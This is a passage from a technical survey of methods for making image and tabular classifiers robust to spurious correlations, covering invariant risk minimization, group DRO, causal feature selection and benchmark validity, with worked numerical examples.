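This is zero for both values of v only if b is 0 and a is 0 or 1. A penalty with unlimited weight therefore leaves two candidates, always predicting 0 and predicting X₁. Their total risks over the two environments are 60 and 30, so the first term selects X₁, the direct cause. A small λ would not be enough, because the rule 0.97 · X₂ has a total risk of 1.9 and squared slopes that add up to 0.7, so it beats X₁ unless λ is above about 39.

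### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on Colored MNIST, which they made from the MNIST digits. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and the digits 5 to 9 the other, then flipped each label with a probability of 25%. They coloured each image red or green according to its final label, but reversed the colour with a probability of 20% in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

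A rule that uses only colour classifies 80% and 90% of the images correctly in the two training environments, an average of 85%, but only 10% in the test. A rule that uses the digit is right 75% of the time in both training and test. The table compares these calculated figures with the results for small neural networks, averaged over ten runs.

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
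|---|---|---|
| Colour alone (calculated) | 85% | 10% |
| Digit alone (calculated) | 75% | 75% |
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The ERM network's training accuracy is higher than 85%, the best that any rule could achieve on new images from the same environments, so it must have memorised some of the flipped labels. Its test accuracy is close to that of the colour rule. IRMv1's accuracy was about 17 points lower than ERM's in training and about 50 points higher in the test. The greyscale network did slightly better than IRMv1, but the experimenters had to know that colour was the problem before they could remove it, whereas for IRMv1 they only supplied the environment of each image.

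Arjovsky and colleagues picked the IRMv1 training settings partly by their accuracy in the test environment but picked the ERM settings arbitrarily, as Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* This makes the 66.9% less impressive. It shows that good settings exist, but a team without pictures from the test environment might not find them.

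### How many environments IRM needs

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear predictors, invariance across enough sufficiently different training environments implies invariance across all environments. The number of environments their theorem requires grows with the number of input variables, and they could not prove a similar result for nonlinear predictors.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, give a precise condition for invariant risk minimization (IRM) to discard spurious features. In their model, the core features have the same distribution for each label in every environment, while the average values of the spurious features vary. All the features contain normally distributed noise. With linear predictors and unlimited data, IRM needs more environments than spurious features to find the best predictor based on the core features.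 Otherwise, its best solution generally uses spurious features.

IRM's condition can allow a classifier that relies only on the landscape, as an invented example with two countries shows. The features are the greenness of the ground and the cloudiness of the sky. For cows, their averages are 2 and 1 in the first country and 1 and 2 in the second. For camels, the averages have the opposite signs. Within each country, the features are uncorrelated for each animal and each has a variance of 1. Each feature is more informative in one country than in the other, but their sum has an average of 3 for cows and −3 for camels, with a variance of 2, in both. The best classifier based on the sum is therefore the same in both countries, which satisfies IRM's condition.

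The sum identifies the animal correctly 98% of the time. A core feature such as a blurred shape, with an average of 1 for cows, −1 for camels and a variance of 1, would do so only 84% of the time. IRM would select the landscape over the shape, because both satisfy the condition and the landscape has a lower risk. In a third country where the landscape averages had the opposite signs, the sum would be right less than 2% of the time. Adding a training country with averages of 2 and 2 would expose the problem, because the sum would then have an average of 4 for cows. But photographs probably have far more than two landscape features that vary, and few datasets come from that many distinct environments.

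Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a nonlinear predictor that nearly satisfies IRMv1 and still fails. When an input's spurious features are close to their averages in some training environment, the predictor uses only the core features. Otherwise it uses all the features, as ERM would. With 100 spurious features and one reasonable definition of "close", it uses all the features on at most about four training inputs in a million, so the penalty is tiny. In an environment far from the training ones, it uses all the features on nearly every input and so behaves like ERM. If the spurious correlations also reverse strongly enough, it is wrong on at least about 97% of inputs.

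The theorem proves that such a predictor exists, but not that training would find it, and it seems an odd rule for a network to learn. Kamath and colleagues also note that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap. In Colored MNIST the environments overlap completely, since all three contain red and green versions of every digit.

Guo and colleagues describe an easier way for a network to satisfy IRM's condition without using the animal. Suppose 90% of the pictures from one country and 10% of those from another show cows, and the rest show camels. A network that recognises the country from the soil or the plants can be right 90% of the time by answering "cow" for the first country and "camel" for the second. IRM's condition compares the meaning of a feature value only between environments where that value occurs. The value "first country" never occurs in the second country,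 so there is nothing to compare, and the network satisfies the condition.

Guo and colleagues built a version of Colored MNIST with three colours that correlate with both the environment and the label. IRM's test accuracy fell sharply once the strength of the colour correlations exceeded 75%, the accuracy with which the digit predicts the label. Balancing the labels within each environment did not solve the problem. IRM did much better with a second penalty that encourages the representations of each class to overlap across environments.

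### The gap between IRM and IRMv1

A predictor can have zero penalty in IRMv1 without satisfying the original condition. Kamath and colleagues show this by reducing Colored MNIST to two clues, the digit and the colour, each of which indicates a label of +1 or −1. The digit is wrong 10% of the time in every environment. The colour is wrong 20% and 25% of the time in the two training environments and 90% of the time in the test environment. The table gives half the mean squared error of the best predictor under each method, assuming unlimited data.

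| Method | Colour wrong 20% | Colour wrong 25% | Colour wrong 90% (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM with the original condition | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with unlimited λ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The original IRM does not use the colour and has the same loss in every environment. IRMv1 relies on the colour even more than ERM does. It predicts 0.96 when both clues indicate +1, and 0.29 when the digit indicates +1 and the colour −1. The correct averages are 0.95 and 0.38 in the first training environment, and 0.93 and 0.50 in the second. In both environments, the first prediction is too high and the second too low. Multiplying both predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would improve one and worsen the other, and these effects cancel, so the slope of the loss is zero. A classifier that could adjust the two predictions separately would correct both,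 but IRMv1 can only multiply them by the same number.

Adding any number of environments in which the colour is wrong less than 28% of the time would not help, because IRMv1 would still produce the same predictor. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) also attributes the failure to the restriction to linear classifiers. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) explains that IRMv1 selects the extra solutions this restriction allows whenever they have a lower training loss than the invariant predictor.

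The practical harm in this example is limited. All three predictors follow the digit when choosing a label, so they are equally accurate and differ only in confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on images with the same proportions, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. IRMv1 did worse relative to ERM when the network processed the digit and the colour separately.

IRMv1 can also fail because data are limited. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which it finds a good predictor and changed the error rates of the clues by at most half a percentage point, to imitate sampling error. With unlimited λ, the best solution was then to predict 0 every time. So λ has to be large, but not too large for the sample, and Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it.

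### Comparisons with ERM

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), who had both helped develop IRM, ran a much broader test in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. Their benchmark, DomainBed, compares nine training methods on seven image datasets under the same conditions. They held out each environment in turn for testing, tried 20 random settings per method and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

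With settings chosen using held-out pictures from the training environments, ERM averaged 67.0% test accuracy and IRM 66.0%. The best of the nine methods averaged 67.2%. Most of IRM's deficit came from DomainNet, a collection of photographs and drawings, where IRM scored 35.7% and ERM 41.2%. On camera-trap pictures from Beery and colleagues, IRM scored 47.9% and ERM 47.2%, a difference within the margin of error.

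Careful training had a larger effect than most of the special methods. The DomainBed version of ERM beat the best earlier results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found on four standard datasets, by 0.8 to 2 points. They attribute this mainly to a larger network, random changes to the training images and careful tuning, and add that other methods might also improve if trained the same way.

These averages don't tell us much about spurious backgrounds. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in every dataset except Colored MNIST, the environments mainly change how the images look, and probably contain no information about the correct label for an image. IRM's advantage should appear where a correlation between a feature and the label varies. On Colored MNIST, the result depended on how they chose the settings:

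| Pictures used to choose the settings | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pictures from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| One training environment left out at a time | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Pictures from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM has a large advantage only in the last row, where the experimenters used information a real team would not have. Held-out pictures from the training environments have the same colour correlations as the training pictures, so choosing settings with them favours networks that use colour. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete unless it includes a way to choose its settings.

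Aubin and colleagues devised the artificial cow-and-camel task as one of six linear problems for testing such methods. IRMv1 had errors of 43%, 50% and 42% in the three environments, slightly worse than ERM and the same as we calculated for a pure green detector. Neither of the two other invariance methods did better than ERM on this task. The animal numbers are tiny, so a model needs very large weights to use them, and gradient descent is slow to learn such weights. Aubin and colleagues also chose the methods' settings using data with the same correlations as the training data, which favours models that rely on the background.

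IRMv1 did much better on a larger version of the X₁, Y and X₂ example. In one environment, its mean squared error was 0.20, compared with 1.62 for ERM and 0.05 for a model trained on data with the spurious features already shuffled. Results on a third problem, with five spurious features, support the condition from Rosenfeld and colleagues. IRMv1 did no better than guessing with three environments, but with about six, its error approached the lowest possible.

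### Training with background labels

If somebody has labelled the background of every training picture, a method can use the rare combinations directly. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, minimises the loss of the worst group:

minimise, over classifiers f, the maximum over groups g of E[ℓ(f(X), Y) given group g].

During training, each of the four Waterbirds groups has a weight in the total loss. After every step, the procedure multiplies each weight by e^(η · the group's loss), where η is a small number, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. With η = 0.01, if one group's loss stays at 2 and another's stays at 0.1, the ratio of the first group's weight to the second's grows by a factor of about 6.7 over 100 steps. The 56 waterbirds on land can therefore influence training as much as the thousands of landbirds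 on land. The classifier doesn't need background labels once training is over.

In Colored MNIST, the choice of groups determines which rule group DRO would learn. If the groups are the combinations of label and colour, a rule that follows the colour is always wrong in two of them, while a rule that follows the digit is right 75% of the time in all four, so group DRO would learn the digit rule. If the groups are the two training environments, the colour rule's worst accuracy is 80% and the digit rule's is 75%, so group DRO would learn the colour rule. In the DomainBed comparison, which used environments as groups, group DRO averaged 65.5%, below ERM.

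Even with the right groups, group DRO can fail if the network fits every training picture perfectly. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so reweighting the groups has little effect. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO helped much more when they prevented a perfect fit, either with a strong penalty on large network weights or by stopping training early. The table shows worst-group accuracy on test pictures from Waterbirds and CelebA.

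| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on weights | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With early stopping, group DRO's average accuracy on Waterbirds was only slightly lower than ERM's, at 93.2% compared with 93.8%. On a language task where words such as "never" are a misleading clue that two sentences contradict each other, group DRO with early stopping raised worst-group accuracy from 66.0% to 77.7%.

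Small groups remain difficult because a network can memorise them. With the strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, while the gap for the largest group was 1.0 point. Sagawa and colleagues therefore propose adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of pictures in the group and C is a constant the developer chooses. This term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the roughly 3,500 landbirds on land.

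Group DRO, like retraining the last layer, requires someone to already know which feature is misleading. But it needs a background label for every training picture, not just for a small balanced set, and at least some training pictures of each combination of animal and background.

### Inferring the groups

Background labels are expensive, so some methods look for pictures with unusual backgrounds without using those labels. Just Train Twice (2021) first trains an ordinary ERM model, then trains a second model that gives more weight to the pictures the first one got wrong. If the first model relied on the background, many of those pictures should show cows on beaches or waterbirds on land.

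Sagawa and colleagues' ERM results show how well this might work on Waterbirds. Their fully trained network made no mistakes on the training pictures, so a second model would have no mistakes to learn from. The network they stopped early got about 14% of the training pictures wrong, or roughly 660. It misclassified 93% of its worst group, which was almost certainly the 56 pictures of waterbirds on land, which would mean 52 mistakes. Those would make up about 8% of all the mistakes, while the group makes up 1.2% of the training set. The group's influence would rise, but most of the extra weight would go to other pictures.

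Environment inference applies a similar idea to IRM. It starts with an ERM model and searches for the division of the pooled data that makes the model's predictions as unstable as possible between the parts. IRM then treats the parts as environments. In Colored MNIST, where ERM follows the colour, the ideal division would put the images whose colour matches the label in one part and the rest in the other. Colour would predict the label correctly 100% of the time in the first part and 0% in the second, while the digit would do so 75% of the time in both. Colour's accuracy would therefore differ much more between these parts than between the original training environments.

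In the two-clue problem from Kamath and colleagues, however, the ERM model relies on the digit, which predicts the label better than colour does in training. Environment inference could then divide the images by whether the digit matches the label. This would make the digit look unstable and the colour stable, so IRM would discard the digit instead of the colour. Neither Just Train Twice nor environment inference needs background labels for training, but both assume that the first model's mistakes come mainly from the spurious feature, and this can't be confirmed from the training data.

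### Generating new backgrounds

A team can also generate the pictures its training data lacks. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, use one program to locate the animal, another to trace its outline and an image generator to paint new surroundings. For Waterbirds, they make four new versions of each training picture, one each with an ocean, a lake, mountains and a forest behind the bird.

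A network then learns to give similar features to versions of the same bird against different backgrounds, and different features to different birds. In the final stage, it learns to name the type of bird, first with equal weight on every group and then with group DRO. The method uses background labels in both training and validation, so the generated pictures don't remove the need for them.

The method reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.5% on Waterbirds. The table compares this with the other results that Yadav and colleagues list, and shows what information each method needs. The figures after ± are standard deviations across runs.

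| Method | Background labels needed | Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 70.8 ± 0.5% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 91.6 ± 1.3% |
| Retraining the last layer | Validation set | 92.3 ± 0.4% |
| DaC, which recombines parts of existing pictures | Validation set | 92.4 ± 0.4% |
| Generated backgrounds (Yadav and colleagues) | Training and validation sets | 92.5 ± 0.3% |

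Yadav and colleagues present 92.5% as the best result, but its 0.1-point lead over DaC is well within the variation between runs. Each of the two waterbird groups has 642 test pictures, so one picture changes a group's accuracy by 0.16 points. Kirichenko and colleagues had already reported 92.9% in 2022 by retraining the last layer, with fewer background labels. ERM scores for the same type of network range from 60.0% to 74.9% across papers, a much wider spread than that between the leading methods.

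The new pictures helped only when combined with training on matching pairs. Without that stage, worst-group accuracy was 89.6%, lower than the 91.6% listed for group DRO without any generated pictures. The paper's description of the data is also inconsistent. According to the text, each generated background is labelled by the scene the researchers requested, which would give about 2,200 waterbirds on land. But the paper lists only 280 in the enlarged training set, five times the original 56, as if every new picture had kept its old background label.

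Waterbirds may be too easy a test to show how these methods differ, because its test pictures contain the same four combinations of bird and background as its training pictures. Yadav and colleagues also used two datasets whose test backgrounds never occur in training. In their version of MetaShift, the training pictures show cats only with indoor objects and dogs only with outdoor ones, and the test pictures show both with shelves. Group DRO scored 67.1% and ERM 61.3%, a much smaller gap than on Waterbirds. This makes sense because the training set has no outdoor cats or indoor dogs for group DRO to weight more heavily.

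Generating those combinations raised worst-group accuracy to 81.7%, compared with 78.3% for DaC. This is better evidence for the method than the Waterbirds score, although the standard deviations are about two points and the test has only 460 pictures. On the other dataset, which contains foxes and wolves in new autumn and dimly lit scenes, the method scored 87.4% and last-layer retraining scored 87.3%. Last-layer retraining trains on validation pictures, which in both datasets come from the same new settings as the test pictures, so it had examples from the settings in which Yadav and colleagues tested it.

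## Whether ignoring non-causal features pays, and what broader data achieves

Methods that discard spurious features usually lose some accuracy in familiar settings to gain some in unfamiliar ones. This is worthwhile only if the relationship between the discarded features and the label changes enough. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, examined 16 real prediction tasks, such as predicting whether a person has diabetes, is unemployed or votes. The data are tables with named columns, such as age and education. This avoids the difficulty with pixels, because one can ask whether each column affects the outcome.

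Nastl and Hardt sorted the features using published research, government sources and advice from a medical practitioner. They called a feature causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the outcome can hardly affect it. For diabetes, the causal features were education, sex, marital status and former smoking. A wider "arguably causal" set adds features that plausibly affect the outcome, even if the outcome may also affect them. Obesity is one, because it raises the risk of diabetes but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. High blood pressure and heart disease are in neither set because diabetes contributes to them, and Nastl and Hardt call such features anti-causal.

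| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Poverty | 54 | 43 | 15 |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

For each task, they trained models on some environments and tested them on others. In the diabetes task, the environments are racial groups. They trained about 42,000 models for the main results, using standard methods for tabular data, methods designed for robustness, and causal methods such as IRM.

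In all 16 tasks, the models that used every feature had the highest accuracy in both the familiar and the new environments, within the margin of error. In theory, causal models need not have the highest accuracy in familiar environments, so the loss of accuracy in a new environment is a more relevant measure. In seven tasks, the models with all features lost significantly less accuracy than the causal models. The causal models lost less in only one task, hospital mortality, where they had learned to predict the more common outcome.

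The small size of the causal sets explains part of this. A model with five features out of 7,491 has little information to use, and in seven tasks the causal models predicted the more common answer for almost everybody. Such a model isn't robust either, because its accuracy falls whenever that answer becomes less common. The arguably causal sets are a fairer test because they contain much more information. In 15 of the 16 tasks, models trained on them lost about as much accuracy in new environments as models trained on all features.

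Five tasks had anti-causal features. On their own, these features predicted no better than a constant guess in familiar environments, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in new ones. But in all five tasks, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in new environments. Doctors benefit in the same way when they use symptoms to infer a disease.

Algorithms that look for stable or causal features did not help. Eight tasks had enough environments for IRM and similar methods, and none of these methods beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction found causes in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt tried it. Another algorithm selected the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, although it is surely an effect of it.

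Nastl and Hardt also checked whether mistakes in sorting the features could explain their results, by removing causal features one at a time and trying 500 random subsets of features per task. The only notable exception was predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly, where models did better in the new environment without the feature naming the skill tested. Since that skill clearly affects the answer, the exception doesn't favour causal predictors.

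They claim only that the theory's assumptions rarely hold in data like these, not that the theory is wrong. Even a true cause can have different effects in different places. For example, smaller classes may have improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee, but they had a much smaller effect in California.

Nastl and Hardt suggest a simple explanation for why using every feature works. If the environments contain the same cases and differ only in how much weight each case has, the best classifier in one is also the best in the others. This holds if the weights depend only on the features, which is a covariate shift, but it can fail if they also depend on the label. With the blurred photographs, two places can contain the same combinations of animal and background in different proportions, so that the best way to use the background differs between them. The explanation therefore assumes much of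 the stability it is meant to explain.

Finding causes is useful for more than accuracy. In *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines*, Godon, Bauvin and colleagues (2023) want simple rules that show scientists which genetic traits might be targets for new drugs. A feature that predicts a disease without causing it would mislead those scientists, even if the prediction held everywhere.

### Whether the right features shifted

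Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that these datasets don't contain the kind of shift that causal predictors should withstand. For three tasks in which the causal models had done especially badly, they checked how much each feature's relationship with the outcome had changed between environments. For many non-causal features, it had changed little or not at all. Some of the largest changes were in features that Nastl and Hardt had classed as causal, such as race and place of birth in the income task.

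A stable feature helps a model whether or not it is a cause, so it is unsurprising that the models with all features did well. Machlanski and colleagues suspect that Nastl and Hardt misclassified some features, or that hidden variables affected both the features and the outcomes. Either problem would violate the conditions of the result about direct causes. But it would also support Nastl and Hardt's practical conclusion, because advice to use only the causes is hard to follow if researchers who consult the literature and a medical practitioner can't identify the stable features.

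To show when causal features do win, Machlanski and colleagues generated data from the equation

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r stands for several non-causal features, and a and b are fixed weights. The number s is 1 in training. In the test, they kept it at 1 or changed it to −1, which reverses the relationship between r and y. We can also calculate what happens in between. Suppose that x and r are independent, and that the term with r and the noise each have mean zero and variance 1. The mean squared errors with unlimited training data are then as follows.

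| Value of s in the test | All features | Causal feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | 5 | 2 |

The causal feature does better once the non-causal relationship loses more than half of its strength, even if that relationship doesn't reverse. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024) likewise concludes that a good test of causal methods needs non-causal correlations that reverse or become weak enough.

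The equation is an odd illustration of a non-causal feature, though, because r appears on the right-hand side. Read literally, the equation makes r a cause of y whose effect changes sign. The experiment therefore shows the advantage of using stable features, which need not be causal.

### Accuracy on the line

In 2021, Miller and colleagues reported that, across many models, those that do better on familiar data also tend to do better on shifted data. They called this pattern "accuracy on the line" because plotting each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on familiar data gives points close to a rising line. If this held generally, a team could improve its results on shifted data by improving its ordinary test score, and would have little need for special methods.

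The blurred photographs show when to expect such a line. Suppose models differ only in how often they follow the background instead of the shape. A model that always follows the shape is 80% accurate everywhere, while one that always follows the background is 90% accurate in the familiar place. The line rises if the background is right 85% of the time in a new place, because the background model is still ahead, but slopes down if the background is right only 70% of the time, because that model falls behind.

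Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a benchmark can't test resistance to spurious features if models with higher in-distribution accuracy also have higher out-of-distribution accuracy on it. They derive conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on such features, and show that this pattern disappears when the conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they audited still showed the pattern. This could explain why Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that special methods hardly improved on ERM. Removing spurious features doesn't raise accuracy on a test where using them does no harm.

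The argument shows what such benchmarks can measure, but not how often harmful shifts occur in practice. If most shifts are mild, ERM may still be the best choice for most purposes. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest building better tests from natural interventions, such as a pandemic. Those tests alone would show how models perform under severe changes, but would reveal little about how common such changes are.

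A rising line can also hide failures on part of a test set. Suppose a shape model classifies 80% of pictures correctly whatever the background, while a background model is right on 95% of pictures with the usual background but only 10% of the rest. If a tenth of the test pictures have an unusual background, the background model scores 86.5% overall and seems better, even though it is 70 points worse on that tenth.

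In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained thousands of models and searched widely used benchmarks for groups of test examples on which the models that were more accurate on familiar data did worse. Some of these groups contained over half of the shifted test set. In one example from *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, an article from MIT's Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems, chest X-ray models with better overall performance did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest cavity.

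A search through a large test set will turn up some examples that break the pattern by chance. Salaudeen and colleagues report that the examples within each group have something in common, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Chance is also unlikely to account for a group as large as half a test set. Still, choosing a group because certain models fail on it exaggerates how badly those models do, as with the CounterAnimal photographs.

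### Benchmarks that disagree

Benchmarks designed specifically for spurious features have problems too. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared the published worst-group accuracies of 22 training methods. The best method on Waterbirds, a form of last-layer retraining, was the second worst on NICO++, another collection of photographs. Across the methods, results on these two benchmarks were negatively correlated, so a method chosen for its results on one might do badly on the other.

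Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a valid benchmark. ERM must do much worse on some groups than on others, since otherwise there is no failure to correct. The benchmark must give different methods different scores. It must also agree more closely with benchmarks that pose a similar problem than with those that don't.

The last requirement needs a measure of how similar two problems are. Bell and colleagues train one model by ERM and another with extra weight on small groups, then compare how well the two predict the labels in the worst group:

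K = log [ P(worst-group labels under the reweighted model) / P(worst-group labels under the ERM model) ].

A large K means the spurious correlation is a major reason the task is hard. K depends on how strong the correlation is and how easily the model can learn each feature. K rose when Bell and colleagues strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds. A version of Waterbirds they made with urban and rural backgrounds had the same K as the original, 1.32.

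The table shows their results for some image benchmarks. The two spread columns give standard deviations in percentage points. The higher a benchmark's agreement score, the more steeply its agreement with other benchmarks falls as the difference between their K values grows.

| Benchmark | K | Spread between groups under ERM | Spread between methods | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
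| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |

ImageNetBG, which uses pictures from Xiao and colleagues, fails all three requirements. It is therefore a poor way to rank methods, but this doesn't undermine the original finding that accuracy falls when the background's class changes. NICO++ has a K of −0.47, which suggests its difficulty has little to do with spurious correlations. This probably explains much of its disagreement with Waterbirds. Each agreement score comes from comparing a benchmark with at most ten others, so small differences between scores mean little.

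Bell and colleagues recommend that a team with its own data calculate K and choose the method that did best on the valid benchmark with the closest K. This approach gave the best or joint best result on five of the eight datasets they tested, mostly by small margins. On MetaShift, it did nearly eight points worse than the method with the best average over valid benchmarks.

They also applied the measure to Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from around the world. Models do worse on objects from non-Western regions. K was low, so removing spurious features would probably not close most of the difference, even though the gap looks like a case of spurious correlation.

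### When an unstable feature helps

A causal predictor needs all of the outcome's direct causes, and few real datasets contain them. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, show how a non-causal feature can stand in for a missing cause. In their main example, C₁ is a hidden cause, C₂ is an observed one, and

- Y ← C₁ + C₂ + noise
- X ← C₁ − C₂ + noise.

X doesn't affect Y, but it contains information about the hidden cause. In medicine, C₁ might be a patient's internal state and X a laboratory measurement that depends on it.

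Suppose C₁, C₂ and both noise terms are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and the training data contain no shifts. The best rule that uses both features is then 1.5·C₂ + 0.5·X, and the best rule that uses only the observed cause is C₂. The table gives the mean squared error of each rule after different changes.

| Change in the new environment | Using C₂ and X | Using C₂ alone |
|---|---|---|
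| None | 1.5 | 2 |
| The mean of C₁ rises by 2 | 2.5 | 6 |
| X has extra noise with variance 16 | 5.5 | 2 |
| C₁ has extra noise with variance 16 | 5.5 | 18 |

When the hidden cause shifts, error rises most for the rule that uses only the observed cause, even though that rule ignores the non-causal feature, X. Using X becomes harmful only if the variance of its own noise rises above 3 in this example, so no fixed choice of features is best for every shift.

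Zuo and Wang therefore let the choice depend on the environment. Their method fits one predictor for each set of features, using the pooled training data. It then measures each predictor's error in each training environment and learns a rule that relates these errors to simple summaries of the features, such as their variances and correlations. Calculating the summaries requires only the features, so the method can choose a predictor for a new environment without labels. However, it needs a batch of examples from the new environment, and training environments in which X sometimes became unreliable.

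Unlabelled data cannot always show whether dropping X will help. The cases in the last two rows of the table have exactly the same distribution of C₂ and X, because either kind of extra noise makes X more variable by the same amount. Yet dropping X lowers the error from 5.5 to 2 in one case and raises it to 18 in the other. To tell them apart, the team would have to know something about the source of the noise.

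Results on real data are modest. Zuo and Wang predicted hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from the weather, treating each day as an environment. Their method had an error of 33.8, compared with 35.1 for ordinary regression. Invariant causal prediction found no stable set of features, so it predicted the average and had an error of 47.4. A more flexible model that adjusted all its weights to the day's weather had the lowest error, 30.4.

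That flexibility can lead to large errors in unfamiliar conditions. When Zuo and Wang predicted incomes in different states, one version of the flexible model had an error of 24.1 in Alaska, whose features were far outside the range of the training states. Ordinary regression had an error of 0.8 there, and the feature-selection method had an error of 0.9. Averaged over all states, the feature-selection method was only slightly better than ordinary regression.

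Eastwood and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, use stable features to work out how to use unstable ones. The model uses the stable features to assign provisional labels in the new place, then learns from those labels what the unstable features indicate there. The blurred photographs show why this can work even though the labels are often wrong.

Suppose the shape is right 80% of the time in every place, the background is right with an unknown probability a, and their errors are independent for each animal. They then indicate the same animal with probability

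0.8a + 0.2(1 − a) = 0.2 + 0.6a.

A team can measure this agreement without labels. If shape and background agree in 74% of the pictures, a is 0.9 and the model should follow the background. If they agree in only 26%, a is 0.1 and the model should predict the opposite of what the background indicates. This policy is right 90% of the time in both places, as in the discussion of robust agents, and it requires only unlabelled pictures and one reliable fact.

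The team has to know that shape is the stable feature, because the unlabelled pictures fit another explanation equally well. Shape and background would also agree on 26% of the pictures if the background were still right 90% of the time and the shape only 20%.

### What more varied data does

Better training data might make these choices less important. In 2022, Fang and colleagues attributed CLIP's robustness to the variety of its training images. Later experiments by Mayilvahanan and colleagues support a narrower version of this claim. CLIP needed training examples in the sketch style, but not a close match for each test sketch.

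Variety in this sense makes the test more familiar. A model trained on millions of drawings may classify a new drawing well, but that isn't evidence that it would classify images accurately in a style missing from its training data.

Size and variety also have different effects. A larger web sample has more cows on beaches but also proportionally more in pastures, which may be why more pictures of the same kind hardly helped a medium-sized CLIP model on the CounterAnimal test. In *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, a Stanford HAI article, Salaudeen warns against assuming that very large datasets guarantee good performance in use.

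*Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) separates data size from variety more directly. It examines models that train on some tables and then make predictions about others. Each training task uses one column as the target and some of the remaining columns as features, so a table with ten columns provides about 5,000 different tasks.

The experimenters kept the tables the same and varied only the number of tasks. With five tasks, the models did barely better than guessing on new tables, and with tens of thousands they did well. They concluded that the number of different relationships a model trains on matters more than the amount of data. But these models receive labelled examples from the new table before they make predictions, so they can learn which features matter there, whereas a classifier shown photos from an unfamiliar beach gets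 no labelled examples from it.

The cow-and-camel example shows how more varied data changes which feature a model relies on. Suppose a team has 10,000 blurred photographs, half of cows and half of camels, and the background matches the label in 90% of them. The 1,000 exceptions are split equally between cows on sand and camels on grass. If the team adds another 1,250 exceptions in the same proportions, the background is right 80% of the time, as often as the shape. Any further exceptions make the shape the better guide, and ERM with enough data will rely on it. Once the team has added 8,000 exceptions in total, the background gives no information about the animal.

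The added data has to break the correlation in both directions. Suppose the team instead adds 4,000 cows on sand and no camels on grass. Sand then has equal numbers of cows and camels, so it no longer predicts either. But 90% of the animals on grass are still cows. Even if the classifier correctly detects the shape of a camel in a pasture, the grass outweighs the shape, and it labels the animal a cow.

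*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports a similar result for training environments in Colored MNIST. Adding a fourth environment in which colour predicts the label correctly 70% of the time left a large performance gap between the worst environment and the others, but the gap nearly closed when colour was correct only 20% of the time in the added environment.

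The average over the training environments explains the difference. With the reversed-colour environment held out for testing, colour is right 85% of the time in the other two. Adding the 70% environment lowers this only to 80%, still above the digit's 75%, so ERM should still rely on colour. Adding the 20% environment instead lowers it to 63%, so ERM should rely on the digit.

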